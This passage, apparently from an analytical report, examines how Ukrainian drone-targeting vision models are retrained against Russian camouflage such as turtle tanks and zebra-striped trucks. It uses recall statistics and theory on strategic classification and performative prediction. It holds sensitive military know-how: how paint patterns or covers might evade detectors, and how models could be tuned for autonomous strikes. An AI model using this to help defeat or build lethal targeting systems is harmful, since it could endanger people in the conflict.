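The Avengers team built a validation set to test its models, using images that don't overlap with the training data. According to CSIS, the set for a model that detects a particular Russian tank includes the tank in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and with an anti-drone net. The developers therefore knew by March 2025 at the latest that covered tanks needed separate attention, and they had a way to measure the problem. They have not published a score for these images, and it is unclear how many there are or whether any show a turtle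 tank.

The number of images determines how much a score would mean. If a model finds 21 of 30 covered tanks, its measured recall is 70 percent, but the margin of error is about 16 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.16

True recall could then plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 86 percent. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 320 separate tanks, or at least separate encounters, since 320 frames of one tank are hardly better than a few. There were too few turtle tanks for this in the spring of 2024, so a developer who retrained a model that May could have checked that it found some of them but not measured how reliably.

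### Delivering the new model

An updated model can reach reconnaissance analysts faster than it reaches strike drones. Avengers analyses the video that drones stream to Vezha, so the ministry can presumably replace the model centrally for every stream at once. A strike drone's model has to be installed on the drone itself and encrypted so that Russian engineers can't easily copy it from a wreck.

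No source describes how drones already delivered to units get new models. A drone launched six weeks after the factory installed its software has a model at least six weeks old, unless someone has updated it since. Drones that units use soon after delivery would have newer models than those they keep in reserve.

The maker of the ZIR targeting kit may be able to shorten some of the earlier steps, because it trains on open-source data and doesn't have to wait for the ministry to release any. But social media overrepresents odd-looking vehicles. Fitting the kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Most of that time goes to adjusting the hardware, so the figure can't be used to estimate retraining lag.

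| Step | What sources describe | What remains an inference | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Operators log vehicles in Vezha | They alert developers to unfamiliar forms | None |
| Collecting | Frames come from Delta; volunteers search social media | Someone searches for more footage of the new form | None for images |
| Labelling | Volunteers and companies follow common rules | Modified vehicles get a consistent class | None |
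| Training | Companies train small models on government computers | Developers update every affected model | None |
| Validation | A separate set includes camouflaged and netted tanks | Developers add new forms promptly | None |
| Delivery | Developers install encrypted models on drones | Drones in storage keep the old model | None |

### Claims about speed

According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers continuously upgrade their models and frequently retrain them to keep up with decoys and camouflage. An earlier statement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, says the ministry keeps training Avengers on new data and that this improves detection of vehicles such as tanks camouflaged in forests. Neither source gives a retraining interval. Brave1 told RFE/RL in 2026 that it was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage, but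 wouldn't discuss specifics.

Other statements describe how quickly the ministry gathers data. This can differ from how quickly developers retrain their models, because a developer could add images every day and still release a new model only twice a year. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (October 2026) cites the ministry as saying that it adds new training data every day. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* (March 2026) similarly describes the data as continuously updated.

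The only concrete figure comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones, missiles and aircraft by their sound. Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of weapon to train its model. It then updates all the listening stations remotely.

Images of a new vehicle form are harder to collect than drone recordings. Every crew builds its own shed, so the sheds vary more than the sounds of drones from the same factory. A tank's appearance also changes with the camera, angle, distance and season. Zvook's fixed stations cover about 20,000 square kilometres, so a single drone can pass several of them and produce several recordings, but a turtle tank is filmed only if a reconnaissance drone is in the right place. The week covers only data collection, not training, testing or delivering the model, and for a rare vehicle form it is probably too short even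 for that.

The ministry's statements roughly date one visual update, the addition of night detection. It was still in development in October 2025, when the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, reported a series of updates to the automatic detection of equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). By August 2026 the ministry said that the system helped identify targets by day and night. Night detection therefore seems to have entered use within about ten months, but the total development time is unknown because there is no start date for the work. It is also a much larger change than a new kind of armour, since every object looks different in a thermal image.

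Even these dates are doubtful. The ministry had already written in Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*, a text about the 2025 version, that Avengers could detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light. Low light isn't the same as night, but the claim makes it harder to tell when the software gained each ability.

A developer can build a first model quickly. Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* reports that Oleksandr Shynkarenko knew almost nothing about machine learning a few weeks before he led a project that identified military targets with 79 percent accuracy. The developer supplied that figure, and the outlet disclaims responsibility for it. The story suggests that the software and training methods are easy to obtain. It doesn't show how long an established team needs to add a new vehicle form to a model,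 test the model against thousands of older images and update drones at the front.

No Ukrainian vision developer seems to have published both the date when a new vehicle form appeared and the date when a retrained model was in use, so the estimates here are guesses based on the separate steps. Updating a model on the ministry's servers to recognise a common new form, such as assault motorcycles, could plausibly take a few weeks, because footage would accumulate quickly and labelling takes days. Updating strike drones to recognise a rare form could take several months, most of which developers would spend waiting for enough examples. A team that prepared synthetic images and a fast update procedure in advance could be faster.

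### Avengers Labs and the Dataroom

During 2026 the ministry gave many more companies access to its data. Tsvyok told LB.ua in June that companies could get datasets through two main channels, the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers.

More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom by June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*. But the datasets the article describes consist of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shahed attack drones. These are useful to companies that build interceptor drones, but of little use to a company that needs images of tanks fitted with cages.

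In August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that Ukrainian companies could train models on Avengers Labs' five million labelled frames. The ministry's list of contents, which may be incomplete, includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, but not trucks, cars, motorcycles or buggies. Companies can request footage to suit their product, for example by flight altitude, camera type or resolution. The sources do not show whether they can also request footage of tanks with cages.

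Avengers Labs should considerably shorten data collection and labelling for most companies. The ministry says a private company could hardly build a dataset of similar size and quality, which is believable given how many drones feed Delta. New users must first pass checks on their owners, business ties and any sanctions, presumably only once.

The platform also adds a delay, because Ukraine's ministry anonymises the data and holds it back for a time to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. Livingstone (2026) reported this in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, when Britain invited up to a dozen firms to apply. The length of the delay isn't public, and Ukrainian companies may get data sooner than British ones. If it is a month, a company that relies on the platform can't start training on a new vehicle form for a month.

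Restricted access could also make labelling mistakes harder to correct. Ritters describes allies as having direct access to the footage, but Ukrainian officials describe a closed system in which companies can't download it. If developers can't browse the images freely either, they would have to rely on the ministry's annotators to notice and correct mistakes, such as a turtle tank labelled as a farm building.

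### What 70 percent leaves open

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's best-known performance figure for its Avengers software is a detection rate of about 70 percent. The ministry's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* reported in 2025 that Avengers could identify that share of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds. In August 2026 the ministry said that the system detected 70 percent of "all enemy targets" in real time.

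Neither version gives separate results for bare, caged and shed-covered vehicles. If c is the share of modified vehicles in the test, the overall figure combines two unknown recalls:

0.70 = (1 − c) × recall on unmodified vehicles + c × recall on modified vehicles

The equation gives the lowest possible recall on modified vehicles if the software finds every unmodified vehicle, and the highest, capped at 100 percent, if it finds none of the unmodified ones.

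| Share of modified vehicles in the test | Lowest possible recall on them | Highest possible recall on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

The ministry hasn't published what share of the test vehicles had been modified. If it was 30 percent or less, the software could have missed every modified vehicle and still reached 70 percent. The figure is informative about modified vehicles only if they made up most of the test.

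The same calculation applies to tanks and trucks. Unarmoured vehicles made up around 90 percent of Russian vehicle losses by mid-2025. If the test footage had a similar mix, recall on unarmoured vehicles must have been between 67 and 78 percent, but recall on tanks and other armoured vehicles could have been anything from 0 to 100 percent. The overall recall figure would then mostly measure how well the software finds trucks and cars.

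Developers may have kept pace with the changes in Russian vehicles, but the identical figures from 2025 and 2026 do not establish this because they seem to count different things. The 2025 figure covers vehicles and equipment, whereas "all enemy targets" could include infantry and drones. If vehicles made up 60 percent of the targets in 2026, the software could have found 70 percent of all targets by finding 80 percent of the vehicles and 55 percent of everything else, or 60 percent of the vehicles and 85 percent of everything else. Vehicle recall would have risen by ten points since 2025 in the first case and fallen by ten in the second. The ministry may also have repeated the old number without a new test.

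Other versions differ in what counts as a success. Digital State UA says that Avengers can "recognize and classify" 70 percent of vehicles and equipment. Labelling a caged tank as a truck would be a failure by that standard, even though the tank would count as found under a looser definition of detection.

Shmyhal, as reported by Euromaidan Press, applied the 70 percent to "unique equipment units" and gave 2.2 seconds as the average time to detect one. This suggests that the ministry counts each vehicle once instead of scoring every frame. If the 2.2 seconds start when a vehicle comes into view, the software analyses an average of about 66 frames, at 30 frames a second, before it reports the vehicle. A caged tank that crosses the confidence threshold only occasionally would still count as detected. This way of counting is sensible for an analyst watching a long reconnaissance video, but it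 could be much too optimistic for a strike drone that has a few seconds to find its target.

The ministry also hasn't explained how it knows the total number of targets. Nobody can mark every vehicle in more than 100,000 video streams a month. If the total comes from the validation set, it depends on which images the team chose. If it comes from the operators' logs, it leaves out every vehicle the operators missed. For example, suppose 100 vehicles appear in a set of streams and operators log 80. If the software finds 56 of those 80, its apparent recall is 70 percent. If it finds only four of the other 20, its true recall is 60 percent. Well-disguised vehicles would be especially common among those that both the operators and the software missed.

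The statements also don't give a false-alarm rate, and a recall of 70 percent means little on its own. If each stream produced one false alarm, people would have to dismiss over 100,000 a month, or more than 3,000 a day. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook but none for Avengers.

### Interests and secrecy

Most of these claims come from people with a reason to make the systems look good. The ministry presented the 70 percent figure to foreign partners at a conference in London and also wrote the Digital State UA text. In August 2026 the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use Avengers Labs. In return, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. The ministry offers its data in such deals, so it benefits if partners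 think highly of the models trained on it.

Maksym Korzhenevsky, who led the group that created Avengers, said in dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022* that some of its models are "perhaps the best in the world today", but he gave no test results. By the time of the interview, he had founded a company that builds AI systems for the Ukrainian government, so a good reputation for Avengers also helped his business. He also said that partners were willing to pay for access to the data alone. This suggests that the data is valuable, but it is weaker evidence that the models recognise disguised vehicles.

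CSIS is independent of the ministry, but much of its information comes from interviews with officials and manufacturers. According to the key findings of its study, AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. The study later lists them among the main problems for recognition software, and says that they confuse both algorithms and human operators. Each statement could be true of different vehicles and models. Without test results, the later statement deserves more weight, because manufacturers have little reason to exaggerate a weakness of their own products.

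Walrus's remarks on labelling are credible for a similar reason, since they describe the work as slow and expensive. But a developer who depends on well-labelled data also benefits if the government pays for more of it.

Officials have good reasons to keep detailed results secret. If the ministry reported, for example, that Avengers finds 75 percent of bare tanks, 60 percent of caged ones and 20 percent of turtle tanks, Russian crews would know which cover to build. They could also use a retraining schedule to estimate how long a new disguise was likely to work. The ministry would have reason to withhold even excellent results, so the lack of a published breakdown is no sign that the results are bad.

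The ministry itself may lack some measurements. Tsvyok told LB.ua in June 2026 that the AI centre wanted to judge its work by how much faster and more accurate strikes became. Asked how it would measure this, Tsvyok said the centre was still working that out with the units involved.

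## The zebra-striped trucks of 2026

According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on 30 May 2026 that a Russian KamAZ truck had appeared in black-and-white stripes. The paint makes the truck easier for people to see, but it was likely meant to evade the software on Ukrainian drones, which had been attacking supply trucks far behind the front since the start of the year.

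### Hornets over the supply roads

The best known of these drones is the Hornet, a US-made fixed-wing polystyrene drone that dives into its target. RFE/RL gives its reported price as $6,000. An officer of the National Guard's First Azov Corps described the campaign in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, published by The War Zone (TWZ). The standard Hornet reaches about 50 km. Ukrainian units extended this to as much as 250 km by modifying the engines and adding Starlink and other communication links.

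Azov tested the modified drones in early winter and began using them in combat in January or February 2026. Public reports came later. On 18 April, the German newspaper BILD described Hornet strikes up to 65 km behind the front, which Khomenko also reported. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, continuing a rise that began in January. The General Staff claimed nearly 7,000 truck losses that month, so the assessed strikes equal less than 2 percent of its total. Analysts can only assess strikes that leave public evidence, so the true number is presumably higher. Even so, the monthly truck totals couldn't show the effect of painting a few vehicles.

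The Azov officer gave two reasons for hunting so far behind the front. First, cargo is more concentrated there. Close to the front, a soldier carries supplies in a backpack and a car might bring 40 litres of fuel, but a tanker in the rear carries several tonnes. Second, the Russians have far more ground to defend. Behind 100 km of front, a strip 50 km deep covers 5,000 square kilometres, and one 300 km deep covers 30,000.

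Ukrainian units divide the roads into sections and send drones along them in what the Azov officer called hunting mode, with a list of vehicles that intelligence officers want destroyed. Hornets usually fly along the road at about 200 metres, according to a Russian blogger quoted in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana. The software may flag a vehicle in the video, and once the operator selects it, the drone dives without further steering. According to the officer, the drone can also identify and attack a target without an operator, but the corps leaves the decision to a person.

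The paint is most likely to matter when the software flags vehicles, because the target lock that follows doesn't depend on recognising a truck. Newdick likewise assumes the painters hoped to avoid detection during the search, before an attack begins.

### Stripes and swirls

*"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 2026) reported on 31 May that the paint on the first KamAZ covered its cab, body, wheels and external equipment. By the next day, Newdick had collected pictures of KamAZ trucks with roughly straight stripes and of a Ural truck with a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The white seems to be painted directly over the standard dark green in most places, though parts may be black.

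Different workshops probably tried different patterns at about the same time. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls could be a sign that the patterns were already evolving, but this is unlikely because only two days separate the report of the first striped truck from Newdick's pictures of both designs. That is too little time for Ukrainian developers to retrain a model and for Russian crews to notice and repaint.

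The photographs show the paint on at least two types of truck. It is unknown how many trucks have it or who ordered it. Its purpose is inferred, though the inference is a good one. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), another republished France 24 article, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. A Russian blogger also named the Hornet as the drone. They may have learned this from the crews or guessed it from the pattern.

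The bloggers disagreed about whether the paint would work. One who had reported it thought it unlikely to have "any effect on modern AI algorithms in kamikaze drones", but added that only combat would show whether it worked. Asked in June about Russian countermeasures, the Azov officer mentioned nets over the roads and men with shotguns every 50 metres, but not paint. The officer said that no Russian method was yet effective, though a Ukrainian officer could be expected to say so, and the stripes were then only days old.

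The painters probably could not test their patterns on the software they wanted to defeat. Russian forces had plenty of Hornet wreckage to study by late May, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). They also captured a Hornet and took it apart, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that it lacked the software that makes it work. The painters could still photograph a truck from above and run the pictures through a free detector, but a pattern that fools one model may do little against another, as Reifschneider found with images of boats.

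Later coverage adds little about whether the stripes worked. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) summarised an article in The Economist that again explained why they might work. The summary doesn't mention any striped truck that escaped a drone or was destroyed by one. Brave1 told RFE/RL in June that it keeps adapting to new camouflage, but this doesn't confirm that anyone had retrained a model on striped trucks.

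Even the Russian army would have trouble finding out whether the paint saves trucks. Suppose drones hit 2 percent of plain trucks on each trip and the paint cuts this to 1 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would have to make about 2,300 trips:

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Ten striped trucks that each made one trip a day would need almost eight months. The striped trucks would also have to use the same roads at the same hours as the plain ones. At these rates, a plain truck making one trip a day would survive 30 days about 55 percent of the time, so a crew that credits the paint when its truck survives a month may be mistaken.

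### Why stripes could confuse a detector

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint could help by pushing trucks out of distribution, meaning they look unlike the images a recognition model was trained on. The outlet names forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol as obvious cues for a Russian vehicle. Stripes cover much of the green and could easily cover a "Z".

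The paint doesn't change the truck's shape, though. Its length, the gap between cab and load bed, and its shadow are the same, and it is still driving along a road. In TNO's tests, covers that mainly changed a vehicle's surface lowered the detector's score much less than nets did. Stripes might have a similarly modest effect, but the boundaries between white and dark green also add sharp edges where the truck has none. Convolutional networks depend heavily on small contours, so stripes could lower the score more than a cover with softer patterns would.

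The effect also depends on distance. If each stripe is 30 cm wide and a pixel covers 10 cm, each stripe is three pixels wide and a truck eight metres long spans 80 pixels. Both the truck and the false edges then show clearly in the image. When a pixel covers 60 cm, it takes in a white stripe and the green one beside it, which blend into a plain greyish colour, and the truck is a pale block 13 pixels long. The pattern would then hardly affect the software, although the lighter colour might matter. Wider stripes would remain visible from farther away but add fewer false edges.

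Naval dazzle painting, which most articles mention, is a poor guide to how the stripes might affect drones. The artist Norman Wilkinson devised the method in 1917 to protect British ships from submarines. To aim a torpedo ahead of a ship, a submarine crew had to judge its speed and heading from signs such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow, and bold shapes made this harder. A drone that can correct its course until impact doesn't need to predict where a truck will be several minutes later. Khomenko reports that Defense Express therefore doubted the old method would work against drones. That objection concerns estimating range and movement, so it doesn't answer Humphreys's point about recognising the truck at all.

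Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. Those images may be easier to get than this suggests, because software can paint stripes onto ordinary pictures of trucks, and flat paint is much simpler to imitate than a net or a bush. Adding even crude black bars to training images recovered part of the accuracy that TNO's detector lost to nets. Developers could also use hundreds of random patterns instead of copying the two in the photographs, so that the model learned to rely less on surface colour.

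Nobody has shown that this would work on striped trucks. Newdick notes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to handle an endless supply of new patterns. A small model on a cheap chip might also get worse at finding plain trucks if it were trained to ignore colour.

### When a person is watching

Most critics of the paint point out that a person can easily see it. Newdick thinks it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, in person or through a camera. According to the Radionavigation Lab, people still fly the drones remotely, and Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike.

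Human authorisation isn't enough to defeat the paint, however, because an operator who only approves or rejects the vehicles the software flags won't catch the ones it misses. The operator can catch those only by also watching the video, which becomes harder with more drones. The Azov officer said that AI lets the corps launch several drones at once, and RFE/RL reports that one operator might oversee several Hornets.

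In an invented example, the software flags 80 percent of green trucks but only 40 percent of striped ones. An operator who glimpses a truck recognises it 50 percent of the time if it is green and 90 percent of the time if it is striped. Each truck stays in view for ten seconds. An operator with several video feeds watches each for four seconds in turn, so with five feeds a full round takes 20 seconds and the chance of glimpsing a given truck is (10 + 4) / 20, or 70 percent. If the software and the operator make independent errors, then:

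Chance of finding a truck = 1 − (1 − chance of a flag) × (1 − chance of a glimpse × chance of recognition)

| Feeds per operator | Chance of a glimpse | Green trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% | 78% |
| 10 | 35% | 84% | 59% |
| Nobody watching | 0% | 80% | 40% |

With one operator per drone, the paint slightly increases the risk to the truck. It begins to help when each operator watches five feeds, and it halves the truck's chance of being found when nobody is watching. The exact point at which it starts to help depends on the invented numbers, but any pattern that confuses software and attracts the human eye should become more useful to the Russians if Ukraine moves to drones that search alone.

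Ukrainian forces can also use one drone to observe a target while another attacks it. In one of Azov's videos, the observer is a fixed-wing drone. If an analyst watching the observer's video can direct the attack, it no longer matters much whether the attacking drone recognises the truck.

### Heat through the paint

Thermal cameras can also detect the striped trucks, because they record heat from the engine and body instead of visible colour. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras. If the thermal camera does most of the detecting, Marijan said, the paint offers very little protection. Defense Express wrote that the paint wouldn't affect thermal sensors at all.

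White paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green, so on a sunny day the trucks' white stripes could be cooler than the dark ones and show up faintly in thermal video. At night this difference would mostly fade, but a recently driven truck would still have a hot engine and exhaust. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, wanted to know whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature and whether crews combine it with thermal camouflage. The published pictures aren't enough to settle either question.

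It is also uncertain which cameras the Hornet carries. Its manufacturer doesn't publish even general specifications, Shumlianskyi notes, and a good thermal camera would take up a noticeable part of a $6,000 budget. If some Hornets have only a daylight camera, the thermal objection doesn't apply to them. Drones with both need software to handle conflicting results, for example when the thermal model detects a truck and the daylight model doesn't. If the software flags a vehicle only when both models detect it, the paint can still prevent a detection. If a detection by either model is enough, the stripes lose most of their value, but the software raises more false alarms.

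### A model that looks for stripes

The pattern could also make the truck easier to target. Newdick suggests that developers could train a drone to detect dazzle paint, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and any vehicle painted that way could be presumed hostile. The stripes would almost certainly identify a truck as the army's, which would help on roads where plain trucks may be civilian or military.

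Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thought that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had seen enough striped trucks. Marijan agreed that retraining was possible but warned about training "too aggressively on a particular pattern". The model might start to flag things that look similar, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. In a town, it might also flag pedestrian crossings and black-and-white kerbs.

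Because striped trucks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a model checks 2,000 vehicles on a shared road, ten of which are striped army trucks. It finds nine of the ten but also flags 1 percent of the other vehicles, about 20, because of a logo, a striped tarpaulin or the shadow of a fence. Only nine of the 29 flags, or 31 percent, are correct. An operator could dismiss most of the false alarms at a glance, but a drone that attacked without an operator's approval would hit about two harmless vehicles for every striped truck.

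Developers can reduce this risk by labelling the striped vehicles as trucks and adding many pictures of striped objects that aren't trucks. The model then has to detect a truck's shape as well as the pattern. But it no longer uses the stripes to identify a truck as military, so the operator has to make that judgement. A separate check for dazzle paint, applied only after the detector has found a truck, would still give some help in identifying military trucks. However, it would confuse a striped army truck with a delivery truck in bold livery, and it would fail as soon as the Russians painted over the stripes.

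### Tyres on bombers

Russia had apparently tried to confuse image software before. A satellite photo from August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage. Newdick's outlet suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored picture of the target. In the same period, Russia painted ships based in Crimea with shading that broke up their outlines. RFE/RL reports that Russia also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Unlike the tyres, which were meant to prevent detection, these outlines are meant to cause a false detection.

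Newdick writes that Schuyler Moore later confirmed the purpose of the tyres. Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command at the time, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) doesn't quite support that claim. In September 2024 Moore used a plane with tyres on its wings as a "classic unclassified example" of something many vision models have difficulty recognising, but did so without mentioning Russia or citing a test. A few months earlier, Moore's colleague Michael Foster had discussed the Russian bombers directly in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, but spoke only of the tyres' "presumed" purpose. Moore and Foster may have known of classified results, but in public they gave an informed opinion.

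Their opinion is still relevant to the trucks, because both measures change what covers the vehicle and leave its shape mostly intact. A bomber covered in tyres is easier to protect this way, because it stands still at a known base and there may be nobody watching the picture from a missile in its final approach. Crews can also rearrange tyres in minutes, whereas repainting a truck takes it off the road for a day or so. But an attacker that knows where a bomber is parked can aim at the coordinates, while a drone searching for a moving truck has to recognise it.

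Moore was mainly concerned with how fast a model can be retrained. If retraining takes six months, Moore argued, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and break the model again. Newdick cites Moore's remark that this means spending "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain", and applies it to endless dazzle patterns. In the transcript, though, the remark depends on retraining taking six months, which Moore offered as a hypothetical, not a measurement. Moore wanted to shorten the delay by letting the soldiers who first notice a disguise label the new images and retrain the model themselves.

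Central Command set up a competition called Desert Sentry to find software for this. It wanted people with little technical training to be able to produce a working model in seven days or less. About 100 companies applied, and the command chose five. In October 2024 five groups of its own staff were to try the products without help from the companies' engineers. The main test was whether the staff could use the software at all, so even a good result would have shown little about how accurately a model built in a week finds a disguised plane.

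## Theory of repeated adaptation by disguise and retraining

Whether retraining a model in seven days is fast enough depends on how often the enemy changes its disguise, how many vehicles use it, and how badly the old model recognizes those vehicles. These values can't be derived from theory, but theory can be used to work out which of them matter most.

### Why a good test score gives no guarantee

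A test score predicts performance in the field only if the vehicles there resemble those in the test images. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 trucks in a test and misses the five that have a white tarpaulin over the cab. As long as one truck in 20 in the field has such a tarpaulin, the detector will still find about 95 percent of them. If Russian crews notice which trucks survive and fit tarpaulins to all their trucks, that share could fall to almost zero, even though the developer measured the original score correctly.

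Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier that has to answer every time can't guarantee a low error rate, because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. Even a crude disguise can work. In one of their examples, people got explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

Their solution gives the classifier a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and lets it choose which ones to decline to classify. It can then pick out inputs that differ from the training data, or a suspiciously dense cluster of similar ones. In a handwriting test, a classifier trained on lower-case letters declined mostly capitals and deliberately repeated errors, and was highly accurate on the rest.

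However, the method may decline to classify images very often. The share of new images it declines can be as high as the share of familiar images it declines plus the distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If it declines 2 percent of familiar images and the distance is 0.3, it may decline up to 32 percent of new ones. An analyst could review those, but a drone searching alone would have to ignore them or risk a mistake. The method also cannot help when the detector misses a truck, because there is then no box to classify. It assumes that the correct label for each image stays the same, so it does not cover civilian cars that soldiers have started using.

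### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats disguise as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant studies it and may then change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. The Contestant gains 1 if accepted and loses 1 if rejected, so a change is worthwhile only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

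"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books, but the school can allow for that by raising its cutoff. If it wants families with at least 50 books, and parents are willing to buy up to 40 more, it can set the cutoff at 90. Families who started with at least 50 can still reach it, and those who started with fewer won't find it worth the money.

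A developer could similarly lower a detector's confidence threshold. If no paint job worth its cost lowers a truck's score by more than 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 will still catch every truck that would have scored at least 0.5 unpainted. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms.

The game describes painted trucks better than caged tanks. Cages and shells restrict the crew's view and the gun, but crews accept this because the structures stop warheads, and they would do so even if no Ukrainian drone carried a detector. A more robust model could therefore lead crews to stop painting stripes, but it wouldn't lead them to remove the cages.

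Hardt and colleagues also warn that keeping a classifier secret isn't a robust defence, because outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. Secrecy probably protects a drone's model better than a bank's credit-scoring model. A bank tells every applicant the result, but a truck crew that survives a trip can't tell whether the software missed the truck or no drone was there.

Even a Jury that knows the costs may be unable to compute its best classifier. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, including the cost of books, but proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to classifiers that only have to beat similar alternatives. These are worst-case results, so a particular problem, such as one with a few paint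 patterns on trucks, may still be easy.

### Performative prediction

Strategic classification covers one round, but Ukrainian developers retrain again and again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when a model changes the data it will later meet, and each new model trains on the data that the last one brought about:

Next model = the model with the lowest average error on the data produced by the current model

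"Performative Prediction" defines two goals for repeated retraining. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error after people have responded to it. A model can be either one without being the other.

In a hypothetical example, one detector is trained only on green trucks, another only on striped trucks and a third on a mixture of the two. Crews know which detector is in use and can repaint their trucks.

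| Detector | Recall on green trucks | Recall on striped trucks | Crews' best choice | Recall after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on green | 0.9 | 0.4 | Stripes | 0.4 |
| Trained on stripes | 0.4 | 0.9 | Green | 0.4 |
| Trained on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | No change | 0.8 |

A developer who always trains on the latest footage alternates between the first two detectors, and recall falls to 0.4 each time the crews repaint. The mixed detector is optimal because repainting gains the crews nothing, but it isn't a stable choice. If the trucks stay green, the latest footage shows only green trucks, and a developer judging by it would conclude that the green-trained detector is ten points better. To keep the mixed detector, the developer has to continue training on a disguise that has disappeared from the front.

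Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining does settle on a stable model under certain conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the result in a simple form:

Distance from the stable model after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × starting distance

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If εβ/γ is 0.5, four rounds of retraining remove at least 15/16 of the distance to the point where the model settles. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

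The proof doesn't apply to this war. It requires an error function with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have. It also assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, but a crew either paints a truck or doesn't. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but Russian workshops learn from experience, so their response to the same model can change. Russian vehicles have also changed mostly in response to drones in general, so much of the shift would have happened whatever model Ukraine used.

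### A simple model of retraining lag

The effect of the delay can be estimated with five quantities. A new vehicle form appears every T days, and a share s of vehicles carries it. The detector's normal recall is r0, but its recall on the new form is only r1 until an updated model is in use L days later. Then:

Average recall = r0 − s(r0 − r1) × min(L, T)/T

The term s(r0 − r1) is the recall lost while the form is unfamiliar, and min(L, T)/T is the fraction of time this loss lasts. With r0 = 0.8, r1 = 0.4 and s = 0.3, the detector loses 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points, until the update. If the update takes 14 days and a new form appears every 60 days, average recall is 0.8 − 0.12 × 14/60, or about 0.77. If a new form appears every 14 days, each update arrives just as the next form replaces the old one, so average recall is 0.68.

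| Retraining lag | New form every 60 days | New form every 30 days | New form every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 14 days | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 28 days | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 60 days | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

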